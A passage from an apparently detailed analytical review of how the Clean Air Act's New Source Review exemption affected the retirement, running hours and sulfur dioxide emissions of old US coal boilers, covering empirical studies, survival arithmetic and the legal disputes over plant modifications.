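The model's weaknesses matter more for how long plants lived. Almost all old boilers were exempt and almost all young ones were not, so the effect of the exemption is hard to separate from that of age. Heutel relied on boilers aged 16 to 25, the only age group that contained both kinds. About 2.3% of the non-exempt boilers in that group closed each year, compared with 0.9% of the exempt ones, but the non-exempt ones were only 1.4% of the sample. By the shares he reports, that is around 300 annual observations and perhaps seven closures. His table also gives the same 2.3% rate, to seven decimal places, for all boilers aged 26 to 35, so one of the two may be a copying error. Exempt and non-exempt boilers differed much more clearly in their equipment, with scrubbers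 on 56% of the non-exempt coal boilers and 11% of the exempt ones.

Heutel also notes that owners may have bargained with regulators over a boiler's official start date. If the owners with the highest clean-up costs bargained hardest, his estimate of the charge is too high.

It may also be too low, because boilers aged 16 to 25 in those years had started up between 1960 and 1978, so none of them fell under the later standard that in practice required a scrubber. In the model, the charge on a 20-year-old coal boiler without a scrubber or low-sulfur coal is 4.8 a year, in units where a new coal boiler costs 1,803. At Heutel's discount rate of about 5%, paying that charge forever has a present value of about 96, or a twentieth of the price of a new boiler. The cost gap for a coal plant begun after 1978 was probably larger.

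Two other features limit what we can learn from the model about retirement. In the real fleet, 7% of boilers over 35 years old closed each year, but the model's closure rates taper off after age 25, so it retires too few old boilers. Its revenue function also stays the same however many boilers close. In the model, abolishing the exemption makes owners scrap almost a fifth of the fleet in a year without changing the price of electricity. The model therefore leaves out how more expensive new plants raise the earnings of old ones.

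### Measuring how strict the rules were

Early comparisons of strict and lenient places used poor measures of strictness. Becker and Henderson list the measures that researchers had used to study where factories locate: politicians' voting records, the existence of environmental laws, ratings of air and water quality, spending on pollution abatement, and the number of staff at state agencies. None of these is specific to an industry, and a figure for a whole state hides the differences between its counties. A state might also spend heavily because it has many dirty plants, regardless of how strict it is with new ones.

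Random errors in such a measure usually make an effect look smaller than it is, which may be why most early studies found that regulation had no effect on where factories were built. Becker and Henderson point to two studies from the 1990s that used counties' non-attainment status instead. Matthew Kahn's study found that manufacturing jobs grew more slowly in non-attainment counties, and Henderson's found fewer polluting plants there.

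The early work on power plants had a similar problem. As far as Bialek and colleagues know, no empirical study before theirs included the states' actual sulfur dioxide rules. The 2025 version of their study found that the exemption lowered a boiler's yearly chance of retirement by 2.4 percentage points.

Even a perfect measure of local strictness would not isolate the exemption's effect, because strict states usually regulate their old plants strictly too. High costs for new plants lengthen an old plant's life, while tough state limits on the old plant shorten it. Bushnell and Wolfram found signs of both effects when they tested retirements. Generating units in strictly regulated areas were more likely to retire than those in lenient areas. But units whose neighbouring areas were also strict were much less likely to retire, which fits the earlier argument about surrounding counties. They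 call this evidence only suggestive.

Regional comparisons also became less useful after 1977, when almost every new coal plant needed a scrubber wherever it was. The ICF estimate of compliance costs given earlier was for areas that met the air-quality standards. In areas that did not, only the lower end of the range was higher, at 0.84 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 0.73. If the scrubber requirement delayed retirements equally everywhere, a comparison between regions would show no effect.

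Comparing countries avoids part of this problem, because national rules differ much more. *Vintage differentiated regulations and plant survival*, by Coysh, Johnstone and colleagues, used data on coal-fired generating units in 31 countries from 1962 to 2012. It measured the difference between the limits on sulfur and nitrogen oxides for new and existing plants, which is much closer to the exemption itself than general strictness is. It used survival analysis, which estimates how long units last when many are still running at the end of the data. According to Bialek and colleagues, the study found that plants retired at a significantly higher age where the difference in limits was greater. Countries also differ in fuel prices, growth in demand and enforcement, any of which could explain part of the difference in retirement age.

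### Which findings agree

| Study | Effect on old plants | Effect on pollution |
|---|---|---|
| Maloney and Brady | Slower replacement under strict rules | Harmful |
| Nelson and colleagues | Average age up 3.29 years | No significant effect from age |
| Stanton | Heavier use when demand is low | Not estimated directly |
| Levinson | No significant difference in age | None reported |
| Becker and Henderson | Large exempt plants survive longer | Harmful |
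| Heutel | Exempt boilers scrapped less when standards tighten | Tighter standards still lower emissions |
| Coysh and colleagues | Later retirement | Studied, but no result given here |

Six of the seven studies, using different data and methods, suggest that exempt plants stayed in use longer or were used more heavily. Levinson's is the exception, and it concerns industries where the rules may have added little to the cost of new equipment. Bushnell and Wolfram also mention that John List, Daniel Millimet and Warren McHone found little effect on plant closures among New York factories in the 1980s.

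The studies agree less about pollution, and much of the disagreement is about what would have replaced the old plants. Maloney and Brady thought that delaying replacement had increased pollution, but in the 1970s a new coal plant did not need a scrubber. In Heutel's simulations, most of the new boilers that tighter standards discouraged would have burned coal.

The least certain finding is the size of the effect on how long plants ran. Nelson and colleagues' 3.29 years is an average over all the plants a company was running, including new ones, and Heutel's simulations count scrapped boilers, so neither figure is the number of extra years an exempt boiler ran.

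## How much longer did exempt boilers run?

Bialek and colleagues come closest to estimating how many extra years exempt boilers ran, in the 2025 version of their study in the Journal of the Association of Environmental and Resource Economists. They estimate that the exemption made a coal boiler 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, less likely to retire in a given year. Exempt boilers also ran about 1,150 more hours a year, or 48 days. Bialek and colleagues put the damage from the additional sulfur dioxide at up to $2.5 billion a year, a calculation they call conservative.

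If the estimates are right, the exemption added about five to eight years to the life of a boiler that would otherwise have lasted 30. The direction of the effect is easier to believe than its size, because the exempt boilers were on average 25 years older than those subject to New Source Review ("covered boilers").

### Which boilers counted as exempt

For their 2022 working paper, Bialek and colleagues assembled records of 1,238 coal boilers at 429 plants between 1985 and 2017. The records came from the annual forms that power companies file with the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency. They counted a boiler as retired if its owner reported it as retired and never brought it back, or if it dropped out of the forms, which gave 542 retirements. Data on operating hours and emissions came from smokestack monitors, whose readings EPA has published since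 1995. Because of other gaps in the data, the analysis of retirements starts in 1990 and does not cover the first twelve years of the exemption.

No dataset records which boilers fell under NSR and from what date, a problem that GAO had acknowledged in a 2012 report, *EPA Needs Better Information on New Source Review Permits*. EPA keeps a database of permits, but contributing to it is voluntary, many NSR permits are missing, and it does not link permits to particular boilers. Plant owners also reported on the energy agency's forms which rules applied to them, but their answers were inconsistent and often implausible.

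Bialek and colleagues used the dates in the law to work out which boilers were exempt. A utility boiler above 73 megawatts was exempt if its construction began before 18 September 1978. Because coal boilers take years to build, the researchers assumed that any that started up after 1988 were covered. For those that started up between 1981 and 1988, they looked up when construction had begun, writing to state environmental departments and sometimes contacting the plants. Commercial and industrial boilers came under the rule later, the larger ones in 1984 and the smaller ones in 1989. As a result, some exempt and some covered boilers started up in the same years of the 1980s, which helps to separate the effect of the exemption from the effect of age.

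The study classifies each boiler by its original status, even if a later modification ended its exemption. An owner would give up the exemption only for a boiler worth upgrading, so a status that changed over time would partly reflect the boiler's quality. However, the study still counts as exempt 275 boilers that lost their exemption when investigations between 1999 and 2015 ended in settlements. This probably makes the estimated effect smaller than the effect on boilers that stayed exempt.

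Owners might also have rushed to start construction before the deadline. Bialek and colleagues think this unlikely, because Congress passed the amendments only thirteen months before the deadline, and a coal boiler needs a lot of capital and many approvals. They could not check because they lacked complete data on construction dates.

### State limits and the choice of coal

The comparison also has to account for state rules, which Bialek and colleagues compiled for the years since 1970. They compared EPA summaries from the 1970s, state codes from the 2000s and the current codes. Where all three sources agreed, the researchers assumed that the limit had never changed. Otherwise, they searched for the date of the change. They left out California and Ohio because the rules were too complex, and Maine and Pennsylvania because the regulatory areas did not follow county lines. The omissions of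 Ohio and Pennsylvania are substantial because both states burned a great deal of coal.

They then estimated the same kind of regression for retirement, hours and emission rate. Leaving out the control variables, it has the form

y = a·E + b·E·S + c·E·N + d·E·R + …

y is the outcome for one boiler in one year, and E is 1 for an exempt boiler and 0 for a covered one. S is the boiler's size in gigawatts, N is 1 in a non-attainment county, and R measures the strictness of the state limit or the NSPS, whichever is stricter. The controls include the boiler's age, owner type, growth in electricity demand, and the price of gas relative to coal.

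The number a is the effect of the exemption on a very small boiler in a county with clean air and no other sulfur limit. In the working paper, the exemption adds 2,531 hours a year to such a boiler's running time and 3.2 percentage points to its chance of surviving the year. The effect on hours falls by 1,936 for each extra gigawatt of capacity, so a 500-megawatt boiler in the same county would run about 1,560 more hours a year because of the exemption. The effect is smaller for large boilers because they run most of the time anyway. State limits also reduce it. Averaged over the boilers in the sample, the exemption adds 787 hours a year and 1.5 percentage points to the chance of survival.

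In non-attainment counties, the exemption's estimated effect on the smallest boilers' survival is about minus 1.7 points. This is odd because new boilers there face the strictest requirements, so the exemption should be worth the most. Bialek and colleagues suggest that states and the public put extra pressure on dirty old plants in these counties, which fits Bushnell and Wolfram's finding that units in strict areas were more likely to retire. The comparison group is also very small, because on average only 1% of the 192 covered boilers were in such counties.

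The regression also controls for the price of sulfur allowances, which affects a boiler more if its coal is high in sulfur. But owners choose their coal with the boiler's future in mind. An owner who expects to close an inefficient boiler may buy low-sulfur coal to avoid paying for a scrubber, which would make low-sulfur coal seem to cause retirements.

To deal with this, Bialek and colleagues used an instrumental variable, in this case something that influences an owner's choice of coal but should not otherwise affect retirement. Coal is expensive to move, so they used the average sulfur content of the country's coal deposits, giving more weight to those closer to the plant. This average is a good predictor of the coal that plants burned. But using it barely changes the results: the effect on a very small boiler's operating time is 2,569 hours without the instrument and 2,531 with it. The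 instrument also corrects only for the choice of coal, not for any other differences between exempt and covered boilers.

### From extra hours to extra sulfur dioxide

Bialek and colleagues combine the three effects on emissions (longer survival, more hours, and more sulfur dioxide per hour) by assuming that coal plants as a whole must produce a fixed amount of electricity, so that every hour an exempt boiler runs is an hour that a covered one does not. In slightly simplified notation, the extra emissions are

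ΔE = (Δh·N + ΔN·h)·(e_old − e_new) + Δe·H

where:

- Δh is the number of extra hours per exempt boiler, and N the number of exempt boilers;
- ΔN is the number of exempt boilers that would otherwise have closed, and h the hours each one runs;
- e_old and e_new are the emissions per hour of exempt and covered boilers;
- Δe is the increase in an exempt boiler's own emissions per hour, and H the total hours that exempt boilers run.

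The working paper puts Δe at 2.05 pounds of SO2 per megawatt of capacity per hour. That comes to about 1,560 tons a year for an exempt boiler of average size (251 megawatts) that runs the average 6,072 hours.

Bialek and colleagues calculate that about 500 exempt boilers owned by private utilities and industrial or commercial firms emitted 5.2 million tons in 1998, 1.6 million tons more than they would have under NSR. By 2017 the difference had shrunk to around 0.5 million tons, as other rules tightened and owners of exempt boilers installed scrubbers.

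These totals could be too low for two reasons. Requiring scrubbers on exempt boilers would have made coal power more expensive, and it probably would have lost business to other fuels, which the formula assumes would not happen. The working paper also uses the effect on a single year's survival for ΔN, which leaves out boilers that the exemption saved in earlier years and that would still be running.

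### Why the published figures differ from the working paper's

The estimates for retirement and hours rose between the working paper and the published version, while the estimated damage fell by a factor of 26.

| | Working paper, 2022 | Published version, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in yearly chance of retirement | 1.5 points | 2.4 points |
| The same as a percentage | 84% of the sample's average rate | 60% |
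| Extra hours per year | 787 | About 1,150 |
| Damage from extra SO2 | $65 billion in 1998, just over $10 billion in 2017 | Up to $2.5 billion a year |

The change seems to have come late. Bialek and colleagues' conference slides from June 2022 and Jack Gregory's dissertation, *Essays on Electricity Economics*, already put the effect on retirement at 1.5 points and the extra hours at around 700. Bialek and colleagues gave the same two figures in slides from February 2023. No public explanation of the change turned up. The published abstract does not give one, and Gregory's web page on the study records only that the journal had asked for a revised version.

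The choice of years could explain only part of the difference in the damage figures, because even the working paper's lowest year is four times the published maximum. More hours and fewer retirements should have raised the damage. The rest of the difference could come from the emission rates, which boilers were included, or the value placed on a ton of SO2. The working paper's figures for 1998 imply damage of about $40,000 a ton. Bialek and colleagues took each county's damage per ton from a study of electric cars by Stephen Holland and others, which estimated the harm from one additional ton in 2011. They acknowledge that applying this estimate to more than a million tons tends to overstate the total. A lower value per ton in the published paper is therefore a plausible explanation, but this is a guess.

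The working paper's 84% and the published 60% for retirement cannot have the same basis. In the working paper, 1.5 points is 84% of the average retirement rate, which implies an average of about 1.8% a year. Exempt boilers make up most of that sample, so the average already includes the effect of the exemption. Adding the 1.5 points back gives about 3.3% without the exemption, so the reduction to compare with the published 60% is 45%.

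The published 60% probably means that 4.0% of boilers would have retired each year without the exemption, and that the exemption cut this to 1.6%. That is close to the rate in the working paper's data, where 542 retirements come to about 1.5% a year. If the 60% were instead a share of the sample average, that average would be 4.0% a year, and the working paper's sample would have had about 1,400 retirements among 1,238 boilers, which is impossible. The first reading would be wrong only if the published version used a very different sample.

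### Turning yearly chances into years

A small difference in the yearly chance of retirement adds up over time. If 4.0% of the remaining boilers retire each year, 44% are still running after 20 years (0.96^20). At 1.6% a year, 72% are. These shares are illustrative because they assume a boiler's chance of retiring stays the same as it ages.

| | Chance of retiring each year | Running after 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
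|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published version, without exemption | 4.0% | 66% | 44% | 29% |
| Published version, with exemption | 1.6% | 85% | 72% | 62% |
| Working paper, without exemption | 3.3% | 71% | 51% | 37% |
| Working paper, with exemption | 1.8% | 83% | 70% | 58% |

At the published rates, a boiler would run for about 17 of the next 20 years with the exemption and 14 without it. It would also run more hours each year. If an exempt boiler runs 6,072 hours a year, the working paper's average, and would run 1,150 fewer without the exemption, then the exemption leads it to run about 50% more hours over the 20 years.

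The constant rates are a poor guide to total lifetimes. At 4.0% a year, half of a group of boilers would close within 17 years, while at 1.6% that would take about 42 years. Boilers become more likely to close as they age, so the exemption would have added less than the 25-year difference.

The size of the correction depends on how steeply a boiler's chance of closing rises with age. If that chance is proportional to age raised to the power k − 1, cutting it by 60% at every age multiplies the median lifetime (the age by which half the boilers have closed) by 2.5^(1/k). The following figures are for boilers with a median lifetime of 30 years without the exemption.

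| How the chance of closing changes with age | k | Median lifetime with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 1 | 75 years |
| Rises in proportion to age | 2 | 47 years |
| Rises with the cube of age | 4 | 38 years |

The last row is probably the closest to reality. In Heutel's data, boilers over 35 were roughly twice as old as exempt boilers aged 16 to 25 and about eight times as likely to close in a given year, as they would be if the closure rate rose with the cube of age. On that basis, the published result means exempt boilers ran about eight extra years, and the working paper's 45% reduction means about five. The exemption began partway through many boilers' lives, but this makes little difference because few boilers close young.

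In the earlier worked example, an exempt machine lasted 35.8 years instead of 30, which is within the same range. Eight years is a long time to postpone a scrubber, but it is much less than the gap between the 30 years Congress expected and the ages many boilers reached.

### Comparing old boilers with young ones

Without any adjustment, the working paper's data point the other way on retirement and hours.

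| Average for each group | Exempt boilers | Covered boilers |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 37 years | 12 years |
| Size | 251 megawatts | 497 megawatts |
| Hours run per year | 6,072 | 7,104 |
| Share that retired | 51% | 14% |
| SO2 per million Btu | 1.03 pounds | 0.35 pounds |

Age and size could explain this, so it does not refute the study. But the estimated benefit of the exemption appears only after the regression controls for age and size. In effect, the regression has to predict how a 37-year-old covered boiler would have behaved, when hardly any existed.

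Bialek and colleagues argue that the remaining error makes their estimates too low. Newer boilers are more efficient, so they should run more and last longer than old ones regardless of the rules. That hides some of the exemption's benefit.

But the way the regression handles age could push the estimate for retirement in the opposite direction. Suppose that 0.5% of boilers close each year at age 12, 1% at age 25 and 4% at age 45, whether or not they are exempt. A straight line through the last two points falls to about minus 1% at age 12. The young covered boilers close about 1.5 percentage points more often than that line predicts, and the difference would wrongly appear as an effect of the exemption. The working paper controls for age, but Bialek and colleagues do not mention allowing the chance of closing to rise faster at higher ages. If they did not, this alone could produce an apparent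 effect as large as the 1.5 points they found.

The best check is to compare boilers of similar age. Bialek and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the boilers that started up between 1972 and 1994, but they could not do this for retirement because too few of these boilers had closed. The retirement result, the most important in the study, therefore rests entirely on comparing old boilers with young ones.

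They describe the results for hours and emissions as consistent with the main ones but smaller, which is generous. In the simplest version of the regression, exempt boilers ran 833 more hours in the full sample but 45 fewer in the narrower one, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. In their preferred version, the effect on a very small boiler's hours fell from 2,531 to 1,118, and the effect on its emission rate fell from 3.9 pounds to 0.2, also indistinguishable from zero. They suggest, reasonably, that mistakes about which boilers were exempt matter more in a small sample and blur the comparison. Age may also explain much of the original difference.

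The boiler counts in this check are also puzzling. The working paper reports 125 exempt and 291 covered boilers in the narrower sample, but only 192 covered boilers in the whole study. The 125 and 291 may be swapped.

In a second check, Bialek and colleagues counted every boiler that started up after the rules took effect as covered, even if its construction had begun earlier. The direct effects were 607 hours and 1.2 points on survival, both statistically significant. This makes it less likely that errors in a few boilers' status produced the whole result, but it doesn't address the difference in age.

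The estimates are probably also less precise than they look. The regression treats each boiler in each year as a separate piece of evidence. But a boiler that runs a lot one year usually runs a lot the next, and its exempt status never changes, so 20 years of data on one boiler provide much less evidence than one year of data on 20 boilers. This affects the estimates for hours more than those for retirement, since a boiler can retire only once.

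### When the extra hours occurred

Stanton had found that utilities favoured exempt plants when demand was low. Bialek and colleagues used a separate regression for each hour of the day and found that exempt boilers ran about 16 minutes longer in every hour. That adds up to nearly 2,400 hours a year, but the average effect was 787, so the 16 minutes must be the effect on a very small boiler. An equal advantage at all hours doesn't fit Stanton's explanation well, because a company needs nearly all its boilers at peak times anyway.

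The electricity that scrubbers use explains little of the difference. After allowing for age and size, exempt boilers delivered only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points more of their output to the grid. The chemicals and maintenance that scrubbers need may matter more, but Bialek and colleagues did not measure them separately.

Until about 2010, exempt boilers ran around 1,000 hours a year more than comparable covered ones. After that the difference was no longer statistically significant, as gas became cheaper and new environmental rules approached. The effect on survival stayed significant, but it varied much more from year to year. The working paper's text puts the survival effect at about 0.17 points a year in this analysis, a ninth of the main estimate. That figure is probably a misprint, since the scale of the accompanying chart runs to 30 points.

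## How does a plant lose its exemption, and what did owners do to keep it?

A coal plant cannot run for forty or fifty years on its original parts. Steam tubes crack and turbine blades wear down, and an owner who keeps replacing them eventually has more or less a new plant. Congress anticipated this in 1977 and applied New Source Review to modified plants as well as new ones. An exempt coal plant that underwent a major modification needed a permit and usually a scrubber, so owners had good reason to avoid major modifications when they made repairs.

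### What counts as a major modification

The Clean Air Act defines a modification as "any physical change in, or change in the method of operation of" a pollution source that increases its emissions. Taken literally, this covers almost any maintenance job at a power plant, as Keohane, Mansur and Voynov note in *Averting Regulatory Enforcement* (2007), a study of how utilities reacted to the threat of lawsuits. EPA therefore narrowed the definition to require a significant increase in emissions and to exclude "routine maintenance, repair, and replacement."

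Flatt and Connolly explain in *'Grandfathered' Air Pollution Sources and Pollution Control* that EPA wanted to allow the small repairs any plant needs, as long as the owner was not trying to run it forever. To decide whether work is routine, EPA weighs its nature, extent, purpose, frequency and cost. No single factor is decisive, so owners could often argue that a large job was routine.

The size of the emissions increase depends on how EPA measures it. Under the New Source Performance Standards, a change to a boiler counts as a modification if the boiler then emits more per hour. NSR compares annual emissions instead. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy Corporation* (2007) describes the 1980 version of the NSR test, which counted an increase if actual annual emissions would exceed the average of the previous two years.

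Suppose a boiler emits 5,000 pounds of SO2 an hour and runs 6,000 hours a year because worn tubes keep shutting it down. After the owner replaces the tubes, the boiler runs 7,000 hours a year. The table also includes a third method, which EPA tried in the 1980s.

| Method | Before the repair | After the repair | Increase? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly rate | 5,000 lb an hour | 5,000 lb an hour | No |
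| Actual annual emissions | 15,000 tons | 17,500 tons | Yes |
| Past emissions against the most the boiler could emit in a year | 15,000 tons | 21,900 tons | Yes, even if its hours never rise |

EPA's regulations treat an increase of 40 tons of SO2 a year as significant. This boiler emits that much in 16 hours, so a repair that prevents one day-long breakdown would exceed the threshold. Overhauls seldom make a boiler burn more coal per hour, but they do let it run for more hours. Nearly all such work would therefore keep the exemption under a test of hourly emissions. Under a test of annual emissions, an owner often has to show that the work was routine or that the extra hours had another cause.

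The legal history gave some support to both readings. Gremillion (2007), in *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy Corporation*, reports that in 1974 EPA changed its definition of a modified source in the forerunner of NSR to match the one in the performance standards. But the 1974 rules did not mention an hourly rate.

### The Port Washington overhaul

The first major dispute concerned a power plant in Port Washington, Wisconsin, with five coal units that had started up between 1935 and 1950. The owner, Wisconsin Electric Power Company (WEPCO), planned a $70.5 million renovation, which EPA (1988) called a "life extension project" in a letter to the company. The renovation would cost about $176 per kilowatt across the five 80-megawatt units, within the $100 to $300 that Cincinnati Gas and Electric had given for this kind of work in 1985.

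EPA decided that the renovation was a modification, and WEPCO went to court. In January 1990 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed with EPA that the work was not routine, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's case summary, *Wisconsin Elec. Power Co. v. Reilly* (1990). But the court rejected the third method in the table, which EPA had used to compare the plant's past emissions with its "potential to emit". That method finds an increase at almost any plant that does not already run all year.

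Economists have tended to report only one half of the ruling or the other. Keohane and colleagues describe it as strongly favouring the industry, while Bushnell and Wolfram write that the court upheld EPA.

In 1992 EPA then issued what the industry calls the WEPCO rule. As Bushnell and Wolfram describe it, an owner could make a plant more efficient without triggering NSR even if its emissions rose, as long as the rise came from the better efficiency or from growing demand for electricity. The owner of the boiler in the example could therefore argue that it ran 1,000 more hours because customers wanted more power, which would be hard to disprove in a growing market.

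### The lawsuits of 1999

Before 1998 utilities had little to fear from the modification rule, which EPA had never enforced vigorously. That year EPA said that utilities did not seem to be reporting changes to their units, and it tentatively decided to drop the allowance for growing demand. It also asked utilities for records of past work. A trade newspaper reported that EPA had asked boiler manufacturers about every coal unit above 25 megawatts built since 1930.

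On 3 November 1999 the Justice Department sued seven utilities on EPA's behalf, and EPA issued an order against the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility. By the end of 2000 these actions covered 46 plants and nine utilities. The government alleged that owners had rebuilt their plants without permits, in some cases 15 to 20 years earlier. It wanted them to install modern pollution controls or close the plants, and to pay fines of up to $27,500 per day for each violation.

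Utilities said that EPA was changing the rules after the fact. Much of the disputed work replaced steam tubes or turbine blades with newer parts of the same kind, and it cost a far smaller share of the plant's value than the Port Washington project had. EPA replied that its interpretation was unchanged and that the projects had added capacity and extended the plants' lives. *New Source Review* (2006), from the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, argues that EPA had been trying since 1989 to make old plants retrofit controls, which Congress had not required.

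The utilities' complaint seems fair for small repairs, since nobody had clearly defined "routine". It is weaker for large overhauls after 1990, because the Seventh Circuit had by then ruled that an expensive life-extension project was a modification.

Detroit Edison's experience shows how the rule could discourage a useful upgrade. In 2000 the company proposed to replace failing turbine blades with a newer design that would make the units more reliable and save fuel. An EPA regional administrator ruled that this would be a major modification. Detroit Edison kept its exemption by agreeing to limit the plant's output to the level before the overhaul, and so gave up some of the benefit. In the example, this would be like promising to keep the boiler at 6,000 hours a year.

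Many of the lawsuits ended in consent decrees, which are settlements that a court enforces. A table from EPA (2024) lists the terms for each unit. From the end of 2011, for example, Alabama Power had to run a scrubber that removed 95% of the sulfur at Unit 3 of the James H. Miller plant. It also had to give up 7,538 SO2 allowances.

Krumholz (2019), in *The Effectiveness of Litigation as a Policy Instrument*, estimates that a third of the American coal fleet came under a consent decree. He finds that the settlements greatly reduced emissions and lowered death rates from heart and lung disease nearby. He also finds suggestive evidence that prices and utility revenues rose after a settlement in states that still regulated electricity prices, so customers there probably paid for much of the equipment.

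### Rules and court rulings since 2002

The George W. Bush administration tried to make the test more lenient. A December 2002 rule let owners in all industries compare past emissions with forecast emissions, excluding any increase that the plant could have accommodated without the project and that was unrelated to it. In 2005 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that part of the rule but struck down its exemptions for units with modern controls and for projects meant to reduce pollution.

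A 2003 rule, which never took effect, would have gone much further. It treated replacing equipment as routine if the new parts did the same job and cost no more than 20% of the unit's value. On a unit worth $500 million, an owner could have spent $100 million on one project and then started another. Bushnell and Wolfram write that the rule effectively removed the risk that an existing plant would have to retrofit controls. New York and other states sued, and the Washington court suspended the rule in December 2003 and struck it down in 2006. The judges reasoned that Congress had written "any physical change", and that an expensive replacement is plainly one.

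The choice between hourly and annual emissions reached the Supreme Court in the case against Duke Energy. Duke carried out 29 large projects at its plants without permits between 1988 and 2000, according to the Federalist Society's summary of the facts, *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy Corp*. The plants then ran for more hours, but their hourly emission rates did not rise, so Duke argued that the projects were not modifications. The appeals court agreed. It reasoned that EPA had to apply the same test to NSR and the performance standards because Congress had used one definition of "modification" for both.

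In April 2007 the Supreme Court unanimously set aside the appeals court's ruling, and eight of the nine justices agreed that EPA could interpret the same word differently in the two programmes. The Seventh Circuit had already rejected the hourly test for NSR in 2006, in a case against the utility Cinergy. Duke's case went back to the lower courts, and the company did not settle until 2015, fifteen years after the government had sued.

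Later cases were mostly about timing and forecasts. In *United States v. Midwest Generation* (2013), the Seventh Circuit held that an owner violates the permit rule once, when construction starts, so the government has five years from then to seek a fine. Under that rule, it was too late to seek fines for many projects from the 1980s and 1990s. Another appeals court twice let EPA pursue Detroit Edison over its emissions forecast for a 2010 overhaul, although the plant's emissions did not rise afterwards.

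The Rush Island plant in Missouri closely resembles the worked example. Its owner, Ameren, replaced worn boiler parts in 2007 and 2010, and a judge found that the company should have expected the units to run and emit more. In 2021 an appeals court upheld an order to install scrubbers. Ameren decided the plant was not worth the expense and closed it in October 2024.

EPA's *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program*, proposed in May 2026, would let owners start building parts that emit nothing, such as concrete pads, utility connections and some buildings, before they have a permit. Existing rules forbid permanent work on a polluting unit, including its foundations and underground pipes, until the owner has a permit. EPA took comments on the proposal until 29 June 2026.

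The proposal covers both new plants and major modifications, and it would change when work may start but not the 40-ton threshold. It could slightly narrow the cost gap between new and exempt plants, because owners could start some construction while waiting for the permit. Since 2017, Representative Morgan Griffith of Virginia has introduced bills in Congress that would apply an hourly test to NSR as well. Under that test, the boiler in the example would keep its exemption.

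### Why the exemption and the modification rule pull in opposite directions

Critics of NSR often complain both that it keeps old plants running and that it stops owners from improving them. These are separate effects. The exemption lengthens a plant's life because a replacement costs more. The fear of losing the exemption discourages repairs and upgrades, which by itself should shorten the plant's life.

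In the earlier model of an ageing machine, an exempt machine lasted 35.8 years when new machines were priced 25% higher and cost an extra 0.5 a year to run. Suppose that when the machine is 30, its owner can pay 10 for an overhaul that cuts upkeep by 2 a year. If the machine stays exempt, the overhaul is worth about 21, so the owner pays for it and keeps the machine until it is almost 45. If the overhaul ends the exemption, the owner must also spend 25 on controls and 0.5 a year to run them. The owner would then pay 35 up front for a benefit of about 14, and so skips the overhaul and retires the machine at 35.8 years.

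| | Does the owner pay for the overhaul? | Age at retirement |
|---|---|---|
| No rule on new machines, no overhaul available | – | 30 |
| Exempt, and the overhaul keeps the exemption | Yes | 44.8 |
| Exempt, but the overhaul ends the exemption | No | 35.8 |

In this example, the modification rule removes nine years of extra life, but the exemption still adds almost six. Bialek and colleagues studied owners who faced both the exemption and the modification rule, so their estimates of how much less often exempt boilers retired measure the combined effect. An exemption that allowed unlimited repairs would probably have kept boilers running even longer.

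The modification rule does not always reduce pollution, though. An overhaul that an owner skips to keep the exemption might have saved fuel, as Detroit Edison's new turbine blades would have. Whether it would have reduced pollution overall depends on how much more the plant would have run, and for how many more years.

### Did owners put off upgrades?

The clearest evidence that owners avoided modifying plants to keep their exemption comes from outside the power industry. List, Millimet and McHone (2004), in *The Unintended Disincentive In The Clean Air Act*, studied more than 2,500 decisions about modifying plants and 2,200 closures in New York State between 1980 and 1990. Plants in non-attainment areas, which had the most to lose by triggering NSR, were less likely to make modifications. The rule did little to hasten the closure of dirty plants. As in the other regional studies, the comparison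 is weakened because counties with bad air also differ from cleaner ones in other ways.

Bushnell and Wolfram compared coal plants with and without scrubbers. Industry estimates put the cost of a scrubber at more than six times that of the next most expensive control, the equipment for nitrogen oxides, so an owner who already has a scrubber loses little by triggering NSR. If fear of the lawsuits changed how owners ran their plants, the change should show up mainly at plants without scrubbers.

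Their 2006 draft covers 329 plants and treats 1998 to 2002 as the period of heightened enforcement. Leaving out some of the controls, it estimates

ln(I) = β·U·P + γ·ln(Q) + plant effect + year effect

where I is what the owner spends on one input at a plant, such as capital or maintenance, and Q is the plant's electricity output. U is 1 for a plant without scrubbers and P is 1 during the enforcement years. So β measures how spending at plants at risk changed in those years, compared with plants that had scrubbers.

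Bushnell and Wolfram's first estimate of β for capital was slightly positive, the opposite of what they expected. But plants with scrubbers were younger and larger, and their capital had already been growing faster before 1998. The two groups followed similar trends until 1998 only when Bushnell and Wolfram excluded plants in the first phase of the Acid Rain Program. With those plants excluded, capital at the plants without scrubbers fell behind after 1998 and caught up by 2004, after the Bush administration had eased enforcement. The gap from 1998 to 2002 was 6.1%, and it was statistically significant in one version of the regression, which corrected for the way breakdowns affect both output and spending.

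The 6.1% may also reflect a larger response than it appears to. The draft calls it a cut in capital spending, but the data measure the accumulated cost of a plant's land, buildings and machinery. If an owner normally added 3% to that total every year, spending would have had to fall by about two-thirds for the gap to average 6.1% over five years. A response that large makes the lack of statistical significance in the other versions more worrying.

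Bushnell and Wolfram found no clear change in spending on operations and maintenance. Their result for fuel efficiency was more precise because they had hourly readings from nearly 900 units, and they could rule out even a 1% loss of efficiency at the units at risk. The published version, *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram 2012), reports the same pattern of lower capital investment at vulnerable plants and no discernible effect on other inputs or emissions.

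This is evidence against the coal industry's claim that NSR was the greatest barrier to more efficient plants, at least over a few years. It is less informative about the long run, because skipping an overhaul for four years might do little harm. The study also compares enforcement periods with each other, so it cannot show how many upgrades owners had already avoided since 1977.

### How did owners react to the threat of a lawsuit?

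An owner who feared a lawsuit could also try to become a less attractive target. Keohane and colleagues tested this by first estimating which plants EPA was likely to sue. Among 249 coal plants with at least one unit from before 1971, the chance of a lawsuit rose by one percentage point for every 1,100 tons in the plant's largest one-year emissions increase between 1985 and 1997. Older plants, plants whose owners had invested more, and plants owned by large companies were also more likely to be sued. Local air quality made no significant difference, which suggests that EPA chose cases partly for their publicity.

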